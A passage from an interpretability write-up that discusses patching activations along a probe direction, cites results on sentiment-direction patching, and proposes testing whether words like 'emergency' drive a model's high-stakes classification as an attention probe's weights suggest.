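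x_j + [(s_j* − s_j) / (v·v)] v

This gives the token the score s_j* and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged. A weak effect could still mean v is a poor match for the direction the model uses. When Tigges and colleagues patched single directions in film reviews, a direction from logistic regression reversed the model's output in 16.8% of cases, compared with 53.5% for a direction trained to change the output and 0.6% for random directions.

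A literature search found no study that patches the high-weight and low-weight positions of an attention probe. The comma experiment comes closest, but its researchers chose the positions from the model's own attention heads and used no attention probe.

A simpler first test would be to edit the text, starting with the "emergency" message. McKenzie and colleagues already prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the model whose activations their probe reads, to classify messages as high-stakes or low-stakes. Giving it the message with and without "emergency" would show whether its own classification also depends on that word. Repeating this with many messages, and comparing the effects of deleting high-weight and low-weight words, would show whether the probe's weights predict which words affect the model's classification.
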